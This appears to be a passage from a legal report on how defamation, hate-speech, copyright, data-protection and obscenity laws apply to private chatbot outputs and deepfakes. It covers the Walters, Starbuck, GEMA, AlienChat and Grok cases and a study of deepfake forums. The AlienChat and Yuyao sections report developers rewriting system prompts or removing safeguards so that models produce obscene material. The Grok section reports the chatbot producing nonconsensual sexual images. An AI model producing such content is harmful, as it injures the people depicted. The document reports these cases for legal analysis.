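New evidence would affect these rules differently. If researchers showed that virtual images lead to abuse or increase demand for real images, American prosecutors could argue that *Osborne* should apply instead of *Stanley*, and Canadian judges might narrow an exception they based partly on low risk. Evidence that virtual images do no harm would not by itself create a defence in England. Proof that ordinary obscene films damage viewers' minds would make little difference to *Stanley*, because the justices did not base the right to watch them at home on a finding that the films were harmless.

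## Laws that apply only when words or works reach someone else

Most laws on harmful words and copied works do not punish people for what they keep to themselves. Defamation, hate-speech, copyright and data protection law all become stricter once a person's words or copies reach somebody else. Lawmakers and judges developed many of these rules with letters, speeches and recordings in mind. They are hard to apply to a chatbot, because it sends words to its user even if the user never shows them to anyone else.

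### Defamation needs only one reader

A defamatory statement is a false one that damages someone's reputation. Someone who sues over it must normally prove publication, which here means only that the statement reached a person other than the one it describes. A letter to one employer is enough. If only the person described receives the letter, they normally can't sue, because it hasn't lowered anyone else's opinion of them. Scots law once let people sue over a statement sent only to them, but an Act that took effect in 2022 now requires another recipient.

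If a landlord asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant and it invents a fraud conviction, the provider has sent a false statement about the tenant to someone else, even if the landlord keeps the answer private. That is normally enough to count as publication in defamation law. If the landlord repeats the accusation to a neighbour, he publishes it too. A tenant who asks the chatbot about himself and gets the same answer can't sue unless he finds someone else who received it.

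A provider might object that the user, not the company, is the author. OpenAI argued early in *Walters v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT helps users draft their own content, so giving a user an answer is not publication. That argument is plausible when a user dictates an accusation and asks for help with the wording, but much less so for the landlord, who asked a question and contributed nothing to the false answer.

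Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought that case in 2023 after a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the complaint came from an unrelated lawsuit, but ChatGPT's summary described it as accusing Walters of fraud and embezzlement. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

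It hurt Walters's case that the only person who read ChatGPT's summary, a journalist, did not believe it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the journalist admitted this, and the judge also held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccurate information.

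The tenant would have a stronger case in the landlord example, because the landlord believed the answer and acted on it, and the tenant lost a home. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes should not decide such a case by itself, since a newspaper could not escape liability by printing "some of this may be wrong" on every page. But a warning makes it less reasonable to rely on an answer without checking it.

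Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. American public figures must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that the judge refused to hold a company liable for every false answer just because its model sometimes invents things. He also reads the ruling as implying that a company does not act with actual malice if it takes steps to reduce such errors. If other judges follow the ruling, a public figure will rarely win over an accidental error, however many people receive it. A private individual like the tenant usually has to prove only negligence.

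#### Later cases

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further than Walters did. In October 2025 he sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Bard, a predecessor of Gemini, had falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the case to continue. She called it "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary precedents at this stage. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta in a similar case but dropped it.

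Starbuck says Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and that he learned this from the chatbot. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a theory for proving actual malice. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence, because a chatbot that can generate false claims about crimes can also generate false claims about its own programming. The judge declined to reject the theory before either side had gathered evidence, but she did not find it true.

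Other cases concern the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers had cancelled contracts after reading a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If Wolf River proves this, it will have shown that readers believed the false claim, which Walters did not show.

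A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over such summaries, barring it from repeating false claims that tied two publishers to scams (Moody, 2026). The court reasoned that a summary contains Google's own statements, whereas an ordinary search result points to someone else's. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the decision.

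German courts can grant this kind of injunction without finding the defendant at fault. This remedy suits a provider's mistakes better than the American focus on damages, because the victim mainly needs the company to stop repeating the falsehood. No plaintiff in these cases had to show that a user had reposted the output.

### Hate speech in private conversation

Defamation law protects a person's reputation, so communicating a statement to one other person can be enough for liability. Hate-speech laws protect groups, and some exclude private conversation. Section 319(2) of Canada's Criminal Code, for example, makes it an offence to wilfully promote hatred against an identifiable group by communicating statements "other than in private conversation".

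The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the offence four to three in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), a case about a schoolteacher who taught antisemitism to his pupils. The majority relied partly on the exception for private conversation to show that Parliament had limited the law's intrusion on free expression. It also said that someone who meant a conversation to be private does not commit the offence if it becomes public through accident or negligence, so a leak from a provider's database should not turn a private request into a crime.

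A man who asks a chatbot for a racist pamphlet and keeps it to himself has probably not communicated anything to another person. If he has, he can argue that the conversation was private. If the chatbot wrote the pamphlet despite its provider's safeguards, the provider probably did not wilfully promote hatred.

An extremist group that builds a chatbot to win converts is harder to excuse. The conversation seems private to each convert, but the group is running a campaign. A judge could reasonably hold that Parliament meant to protect people who talk candidly to friends, not an organisation that addresses 100,000 strangers one at a time. The group could reply that the wording of the exception does not limit how many private conversations someone may have. No Canadian appeal court appears to have decided the point.

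#### Britain's dwelling exception and Scotland's choice

The Public Order Act 1986, which now covers England and Wales, makes it an offence to use words or display written material to stir up racial hatred, even on private premises. But a person commits no offence by speaking inside a dwelling if only people in that dwelling or another one hear the words. Because the exception depends on place, it covers a speech to forty guests in a large house but not a whispered conversation between two people in an otherwise empty office.

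The exception helps a user at home more than a provider, whose servers are not in anyone's dwelling. A separate offence in the Act covers publishing or distributing written material to the public or a section of it. In *R. v. Sheppard* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld convictions over racist material on a website without requiring proof that members of the public had read it. Prosecutors could try to argue that a chatbot open to anyone is similar, though a chatbot, unlike a website that offers everyone the same page, writes its answer only after a user asks.

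Scotland dropped the dwelling exception when it passed the Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021, which took effect in April 2024. Humza Yousaf, then the justice secretary, argued that someone who deliberately stirs up hatred among family and guests can do as much harm as someone who does it outside. A guest who decides to attack a mosque after hearing such speech at dinner is as dangerous as one who heard it in public. The experiments on AI persuasion support his assumption that private conversation can change minds, though they did not test incitement to hatred.

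Critics objected that the police might question guests, or even children, about what someone said over dinner. People might then speak less freely at home, where they most need to test bad ideas and hear a relative's objections. The Scottish Act partly addresses this worry by generally requiring threatening or abusive behaviour and an intention to stir up hatred, although the test for racial hatred is broader. People may still fear investigation, since the police may have to ask questions before they know what someone intended.

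In 2021 the Law Commission, which advises on the law of England and Wales, recommended protecting private conversations wherever they take place, rather than anything people say in a dwelling. This would be a better rule for people. For AI systems, lawmakers would have to decide whether an exchange with a company's software counts as a conversation. The reasons for protecting privacy apply to the user whether or not it does.

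### Copying at home and performing in public

Copyright gives authors control over copying as well as public performance, so even a copy made at home needs an exception. Under European Union law, member states may allow copying for private, non-commercial use if authors receive fair compensation, which many countries fund through a levy on devices and blank media. The United States has no general exception for private copying, but its Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people could record television programmes at home to watch later.

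Singing someone else's song in the shower doesn't infringe copyright, because the performance right covers only public performances. Courts have had more trouble with companies that send a separate copy to each customer. In 2008 an American appeals court approved a cable company's remote recorder, partly because each customer received a transmission from their own copy. Aereo then built a television service on the same idea. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned them a small antenna, made them a separate copy and streamed it only to them.

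In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that Aereo was performing the programmes publicly. The majority thought the separate antennas and copies made no meaningful difference to viewers or to the owners of the programmes. The dissenting justices thought the subscribers, who chose what to watch, were performing them. The majority stressed how closely Aereo resembled cable television and left open how its reasoning applied to other technologies, so the case does not settle the status of chatbots. But it shows that a court can treat individual transmissions, taken together, as a public performance.

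A Munich court applied similar thinking to a chatbot in *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both by storing them in its models and by reproducing them in answers. It also held that the answers made the lyrics available to the public, even though each answer appeared in a single user's chat.

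OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs. The court disagreed, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models, and the users had typed only simple requests. The outcome might be different with a more elaborate prompt. For example, a user who pasted in most of a song and asked for the last line would have supplied much of the work himself.

If a parent asks an OpenAI model for a birthday song and sings it at home, the answer can be a lawful private copy for the parent and an infringement by OpenAI. Private-copying exceptions protect individuals who copy for themselves, and German law withdraws that protection only if the source is obviously unlawful.

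The first half of the Munich ruling could affect people who never generate the lyrics, because someone who downloads an open-weight model that contains copies of songs may also download the copies. The English High Court took a narrower view in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025. It held that a model is not an infringing copy if it does not store the works it was trained on. The two courts were applying different laws to different models, and the Munich ruling was open to appeal.

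### When the household exemption ends

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how people and organisations use information about identifiable individuals. It does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household" activity, such as keeping an address book. Without this exemption, someone who wrote about his sister in a digital diary might have to give her a privacy notice.

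The EU's Court of Justice set an early limit on the exemption in the case of Bodil Lindqvist (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish church. She had made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was on partial medical leave. The pages were friendly in tone and earned her nothing, but the Court held that the exemption did not cover them because anyone on the internet could read them.

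Ben's sexual deepfake of Anna also uses personal data. He can claim the household exemption while he makes and keeps the video at home, but he loses that exemption if he posts it publicly. Data protection law is stricter here than the EU's guidelines on AI labels, which treat an individual's social media post as personal even if it reaches a large audience.

A person can lose the exemption without publishing anything. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man whose family had suffered attacks installed a camera on his house that also filmed the street. He had not put the footage online, but the Court held that this was not a purely household activity because the camera filmed beyond his own private space. A user who secretly recorded colleagues to train a private replica of them might lose the exemption for the same reason. The case helps Anna less if Ben used only the holiday video she had posted.

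The exemption has never covered companies that supply the means for other people's personal activities. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and the answer included the false claim that he had murdered two of his sons. Since he was the only known reader, he would have struggled to prove publication in a defamation case. The complaint relied instead on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, which applies whether or not anyone else sees the data.

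### AlienChat

In the AlienChat case, Chinese courts had to decide whether developers commit a crime when their software writes sexual text for one user at a time. AlienChat, a companion app launched in June 2023, let users talk to invented characters. It sent their messages to a language model from outside China, along with a system prompt (standing instructions for how the model should behave). According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the prompt included a statement that "explicit language, graphic violence, dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected".

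The police detained two developers, whom the newspaper calls Wang and Li, in April 2024 after a user complained. The app then had more than 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who had paid a total of about 3.63 million yuan ($520,000). As 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports, examiners read 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene chat.

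Investigators, prosecutors and judges repeatedly disagreed about which offence fitted Wang's case. 刘 (2026) traces how the charge changed in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a report for The Beijing News. "Producing" and "disseminating" below mean making and spreading obscene material for profit.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing |
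| Prosecutors approve his arrest | Producing and disseminating, and illegal use of information networks |
| Police pass the case to prosecutors | Producing, and illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors bring the case to court | Disseminating |
| Trial court convicts, September 2025 | Producing |
| Appeal court convicts, December 3, 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

A person can produce an obscene text without showing it to anyone, but disseminating it requires a recipient. The trial court classified the developers' conduct as production because they had written and modified the system prompt to get past the model's restrictions, which made a continuous supply of obscene text possible. On that theory, it did not matter that each user's chats stayed private.

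Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, denied that his client had meant to build a pornographic app. He said the prompt was meant to make the characters better at meeting users' emotional needs and that the underlying models already tended towards sexual replies. He also argued that users had steered the conversations, that nobody had shared them publicly and that it was hard to identify any harm. The law professor Yan Erpeng argued that developers at most help users create sexual text, so punishing developers is questionable when nobody has charged the users.

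Yan's objection is weaker if the offence is selling the material. American law protects a man who keeps an obscene film at home but not the shop that sold it to him. The objection is stronger against the word "producing", since the users chose the scenes and wrote half of each conversation. An unnamed analyst told the South China Morning Post that even private chats could disrupt public order if developers had designed a model to give users explicit content.

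Zhang (2026) reported in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the appeal court in Shanghai adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to consider expert evidence. After a second hearing in May, the court upheld both prison sentences on December 3: four years for one developer and 18 months for the other. A defendant's family and a defence lawyer disclosed the outcome, and press reports did not include the court's reasons. By adding dissemination, the judges may have accepted that sending text to paying users one by one counts as spreading it. They may also have had in mind the app's rankings of popular characters and its rewards for the people who wrote them.

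#### A similar case about images

Judges in Yuyao, a city in Zhejiang province, explained their reasoning more fully in a case about a service that produced sexual chats and pictures. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes how a programmer named Zheng and five others removed a model's safeguards and charged users for the results. The service generated over 370,000 still images and 6,000 moving ones but earned only about $24,000. The court sentenced all six to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for producing obscene material for profit, and none appealed.

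The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a system the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantial control over the output. This test is sensible for a service designed to produce pornography. It would be too broad if a court applied it to every general chatbot, whose provider also builds the system but tries to stop such output.

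One of the Yuyao judges, Zhu Zhanglin, said that sentences should depend on how far the material had spread, whether it circulated publicly or stayed within closed interactions, and whether it was mass-produced or generated on request. She also warned against relying too heavily on raw counts, because AI can produce thousands of images with little effort. Under her approach, the developers can still be guilty if the material had no audience, but their sentences can be shorter.

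#### Private messages between people

Chinese law has no clear general exception for private messages. Judicial rules translated by DigiChina list instant messaging and email among the ways of disseminating obscene material. Newsgd's *Sending obscene content in private or allowing chat group sharing illegal* describes a man in Huizhou who forwarded 54 obscene clips to his WeChat contacts. A court found that he had broken the law even though he made no money.

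China's revised public-security law, which took effect in January 2026, caused public alarm about intimate messages. The law professor Ji Ying told China Daily that it was aimed at mass distribution, sharing in groups and sending material to minors, and would not target one-to-one exchanges between relatives and friends. If the authorities follow that reading, a couple may exchange sexual messages, but a company may not sell similar messages to each of them. That distinction is defensible because the couple's relationship deserves privacy, while the company is selling to 24,000 customers.

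### Three reasons for requiring an audience

#### No harm without an audience

A defamatory diary doesn't damage anyone's reputation while only its author has read it, and neither does the mayor's video while it stays on the requester's laptop. The invented fraud conviction is different because the landlord is the audience. This reason therefore applies to an output only if the requester already knows what it is and the harm would come from other people seeing it.

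This reason is even weaker for a provider whose model gives millions of people the same false answer. In *Aereo* and the Munich ruling on song lyrics, the courts considered the service as a whole rather than each delivery separately. Courts in defamation cases could do the same when deciding how much care a company should have taken, even though each answer went to one person.

#### Respect for private life

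Even a harmful private conversation may deserve protection, because people need some place to speak without the state listening. This need best explains Canada's exception and the GDPR's household exemption, and it is still a good reason to protect a chatbot's users, however many there are. It does not justify protecting the provider, because a company that runs a chatbot for millions of strangers is not confiding in any of them.

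Users can still lose their privacy when the state prosecutes only the company. In the AlienChat case, examiners read thousands of intimate conversations by users who had not been charged. They could have learned much from the system prompt and from opening their own accounts. Courts should ask for users' chats only when such evidence can't answer the question, for instance when someone must prove what a particular landlord read.

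#### Ease of proof

Requiring publication spares courts many disputes they could not settle reliably. To decide what one person said to another at home, a court usually has to choose between their memories, whereas a published article leaves a copy that everyone can inspect.

What a hosted chatbot said is easier to prove, because the provider often has a transcript and anyone can test the system. If a chatbot falsely accuses the tenant in 2% of its answers, a tester who asks 200 times has a 98% chance of seeing the accusation at least once. Testing cannot show that the landlord received or believed the accusation, and it is less reliable if the company has since changed the model. A model on someone's home computer may leave no transcript, so difficulty of proof is still a reason to leave home users alone, but it is a weak reason to exempt a company that keeps transcripts.

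## New laws on deepfakes and chatbots: making, keeping or sharing

Most defamation and hate-speech law was written before people could make a convincing fake film without a studio. Since 2024, lawmakers in several countries have written new rules for sexual deepfakes. Some cover only sharing, while others also cover making a deepfake, keeping one or supplying the software.

| Law | Sharing | Making | Keeping or viewing | Supplying tools | Status in December 2026 |
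|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Yes | No | No | No | In force; platforms' removal duty began in May 2026 |
| EU directive on violence against women | Yes, if public and likely to cause serious harm | Only if publication follows | No | No | Member states have until June 2027 to apply it |
| England and Wales | Yes | Yes, and requesting | No general offence for images of adults | Yes | In force; making since February 2026, tools since June 2026 |
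| South Korea's 2024 amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In force since October 2024 |
| EU AI Act ban | No | No | No | Yes | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification law | No | No | No | Yes | Passed in May 2026 |

Suppose Ben, in Öhman's puzzle, secretly makes a pornographic deepfake of Anna and shows it to nobody. He commits no crime under the Take It Down Act, and the EU directive does not require member states to punish him. In England, making the video is an offence. South Korean law covers both making and keeping it.

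### Sharing

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant caused or intended harm by publishing it, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that it does not depict something the person voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor.

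The Act separately requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*). The duty applies to services that mainly host users' content, so it doesn't cover a file on Ben's laptop. Critics worry that platforms with two days to decide will delete lawful pictures whenever anyone complains. That is a real drawback, but a platform can restore a picture it deleted by mistake, whereas nobody can reliably recall the copies of a deepfake.

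The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise making a sexual deepfake and then making it accessible to the public, if this is likely to seriously harm the person depicted. Under the directive's preamble, material is "accessible to the public" if it could reach a number of people. Sending the deepfake only to Anna's employer might therefore fall outside the offence, however much it hurt her. Member states may pass stricter laws. English law covers this case because showing an intimate image to one other person counts as sharing it.

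### Making and requesting

JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* traces two offences in England and Wales to section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. One covers creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and the other covers requesting such an image. Both took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker wanted to share the image or upset the person in it.

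The image must look like a photograph or film, so a pencil sketch of Anna is outside the offence, however explicit it is. Kirkpatrick draws a similar moral line between a drawing and an AI-generated video, but the English offence depends on how the image looks, not on how someone made it.

The requesting offence covers people who get somebody else to make a deepfake. Without it, Ben could pay a stranger on a forum to make the video and say he had created nothing.

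Some American states also punish people for making intimate deepfakes. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 laws on intimate deepfakes from 44 states and found that most target individuals who create, request or spread them. Texas, for example, made it an offence in 2025 to create one without consent. An American who makes a deepfake and keeps it private may therefore break state law without breaking the Take It Down Act.

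### Keeping and viewing

South Korea changed its law after journalists and activists exposed Telegram groups where members traded sexual deepfakes of students, teachers and other women they knew. In September 2024, the National Assembly passed an amendment that allows up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $22,000) for possessing, buying, storing or watching sexual deepfakes. It also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing them from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute them.

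A viewing offence covers members of a closed group who don't make or post anything but give others a reason to do so. It is also the most intrusive kind of rule, because proof that someone watched a video usually has to come from their device or a company's records. A person can also open a link without knowing what it leads to.

England has no equivalent for ordinary sexual deepfakes of adults. If Ben sent the video to a friend, he would be guilty of sharing it, but the friend could generally keep his copy. If Ben were convicted, a judge could order him to delete his own copy under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and breaching that order would be a crime (Kingsley Napley, 2026).

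### Supplying the tools

"Nudification" services turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 Tech Transparency Project investigation that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could do this. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, although many probably wanted other features. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. An audit of 85 nudification websites found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them. A law aimed at suppliers therefore has far fewer targets than one aimed at users.

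Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence in England and Wales, from June 29, 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. A thing counts as made or supplied for that use if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think it was. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using it to create images without consent.

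This wording separates an app that advertises undressing people in photos from a general image model that somebody misuses. Cases between these two are harder, such as a general chatbot whose provider knows that thousands of people use it to undress strangers and does little about it. The longer the provider lets this continue, the harder it is to argue that the tool is not for that use.

The offence can also apply to someone who never supplies anything. If Ben adapts an open-weight model on his own computer to produce fake nudes of Anna, he may have "adapted a thing" for the forbidden use before he generates any images. Merely possessing a ready-made tool is not an offence under this section. Parliament was stricter about tools that generate child sexual abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* lists possessing one as a crime with a maximum sentence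 of five years.

The EU regulates the product through the AI Act, which bans systems that make intimate deepfakes. In the United States, Ding and colleagues found that only five of the 63 state laws explicitly target technology companies, and two of those, in California and New York, concern websites or social media rather than AI tools.

The American laws on tools also use different tests. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that someone used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's law depends on what the tool's maker designed it for, so a nudification app that nobody had used yet might be illegal there but not in Arkansas. Minnesota's law, which came after the review, forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify an image with it, even if no one shares the result.

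### Election deepfakes

American lawmakers have mostly limited their rules on political deepfakes to distribution. More than half the states have laws on deepfakes in elections, which typically apply only in the weeks or months before a vote. A 2019 Texas law, one of the earliest, covers someone who creates a deceptive video and causes its publication within 30 days of an election. A law like that does not cover the requester who keeps the mayor's false confession on his laptop.

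Some of these laws have failed in court. In 2024 California banned the malicious distribution of materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 for violating freedom of speech. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post. Kohls also challenged a similar Minnesota law, but in 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend it because he lacked standing and a fellow plaintiff had waited too long to sue. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

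Political deepfakes thus reverse the pattern in the American obscenity cases, where a man could keep a film at home but had no right to sell it. A fake video of the mayor does its harm in public, but that is also where it has value as satire or criticism. If a legislature waits until the video is distributed, it acts when the harm can best be measured, but also when the Constitution most strongly protects political speech.

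### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In late December 2025, users of X found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to put her in a bikini or take off her clothes. Some of the resulting images showed children. Grok posted the images as public replies, so a single step both created and distributed them, and the person depicted could find them under her own post.

Ding and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Grok was producing more than 6,700 such images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Outsiders could make these estimates only because Grok posted the images publicly, and they could not count what people made privately in the separate Grok app.

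On January 9, X restricted image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues point out that people who did not pay could still use the same model on grok.com, in the mobile app and in other parts of X. The change reduced public posting by non-subscribers but did not stop them from making the images, and subscribers could still do both. X then said it had taken measures to stop users from editing pictures into explicit images. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, called this a "welcome development" on January 15 but kept its investigation open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

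The new measures do not seem to have been enough. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings, reported by Reuters, that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented. When a user has said this, the provider can no longer claim that it had to guess about consent. Pressure also came from outside government. In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

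Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and began a formal investigation on January 12. California started an inquiry soon afterwards, and the European Commission followed on January 26. On February 3, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It is examining how the companies used personal data to develop and run Grok, so it can consider images that the requester never shared.

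#### Why private images fell outside the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's powers were narrower. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk that people will encounter illegal content, but Parliament designed it for search engines and services where users encounter each other's content. In a statement on February 3, 2026, Ofcom (2026) explained that the illegal-content duties cover an AI-generated image only if users can share it with each other on the service or encounter it through search. The duties generally don't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet.

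Suppose three people ask Grok for the same fake nude of Anna. One asks in a public reply on X. Another uses the standalone app and then uploads the picture to X. The third uses the app and keeps the picture private. X has duties for the first two pictures because they appear on its platform. Nobody has an illegal-content duty for the third, although the model and the image are the same.

Ofcom said it was currently unable to investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It was considering whether to investigate xAI under another part of the Act, which may require chatbots that can generate pornography to check users' ages. But age checks protect the person looking at the picture. They might stop a 15-year-old from making a deepfake of Anna, but they wouldn't stop Ben.

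The creation offence took effect three days later, on February 6. A man who asked the app for a fake nude of Anna could now be guilty of a crime, while the Online Safety Act still gave the company that made it for him no duty to prevent it. This is the wrong way round, because the company can block thousands of such requests with one change to its system, whereas the police have to find each man separately.

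#### What Parliament and Ofcom have done since

In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, dated March 2, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged to the House of Lords that the Act applied unevenly to generative AI. They proposed a power to bring unregulated AI services under the Act and make them reduce the risk of illegal AI-generated content. In a letter of February 23, they had also set out a plan to make creating and requesting intimate deepfakes "priority" offences, which regulated services must take active steps to prevent.

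The Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the government will probably use powers in the Act to extend the Online Safety Act through regulations. Such a power places no duty on any chatbot until ministers make regulations under it. Critics dislike how broad the power is. Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that the proposal would let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Ministers can make regulations quickly, which suits a fast-moving technology, but Parliament gets much less chance to change regulations than to change a bill.

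On March 18 the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* predicted that the government would oppose this in the House of Commons because ministers preferred regulation. But Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists developing or making available certain chatbots as an offence in the finished Act.

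Parliament also tightened the rules on sharing. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says platforms must remove non-consensual intimate images as soon as reasonably practical, and within 48 hours of a report. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* adds that individuals can face criminal liability if they fail to comply. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

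Ofcom has not yet reached a decision about X. It tested X and Grok on X in February and March, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. On October 14 it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator is still gathering evidence and that any fine could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

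Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess even in private, but Ofcom's newest rules limit where companies must look for it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will have to search for it proactively only in what users share publicly. Ofcom said it had no power to make companies scan people's devices. If Parliament approves, the rules will take effect in February 2027.

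### Did a new law and a site closure reduce sharing?

If laws against sharing deepfakes worked well, there would be less need to regulate making them. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines what happened after two events in 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, and MrDeepfakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, shut down on May 5 after losing a key service provider.

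They collected activity from 4chan and from two large pornography forums, which they call Website A and Website B, between November 2024 and September 2025. For each deepfake section, they built a "synthetic control", a mix of the same site's other pornography sections, weighted so that its activity closely matched the deepfake section's before the two events. If the events had made no difference, activity in the two should have stayed close afterwards, so the gap between them is the estimated effect.

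| Section | Average weekly change compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes: posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 |
| Website B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes": posts | +17 (not statistically significant) |
| Website B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 (not statistically significant) |
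| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 |

The 4chan board had about 10,000 posts a week during the study, so the increase there was large. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a random sample of 1,000 of the board's opening posts and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. The targets were often girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for the other sections, treating each in turn as the target. The deepfake section on Website A stood out more than any of the 26 others, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. 4chan had only nine usable comparisons, so even the most extreme result there would have had at least a 10% probability of arising by chance.

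Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users moved to other sites and that activity did not fall overall. Movement probably cannot explain the whole increase, because MrDeepfakes had fewer than 50,000 posts in about seven years, an average of under 200 a week, and Website A alone gained several times that many per week. These figures are for posts, not views, and the closure may have reduced the audience for individual videos.

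The claim that the law and the closure caused the increase is less convincing. On Website A, activity began to rise in mid-March, before either event and around the date of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also offline for 11 days in April. AI tools were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased activity in deepfake sections without affecting ordinary pornography. The synthetic control cannot remove that effect. The results from Website B fit this explanation, because its "AI-generated" section grew and its "Fakes" section did not. Many of the pictures in the "AI-generated" section may not show real people.

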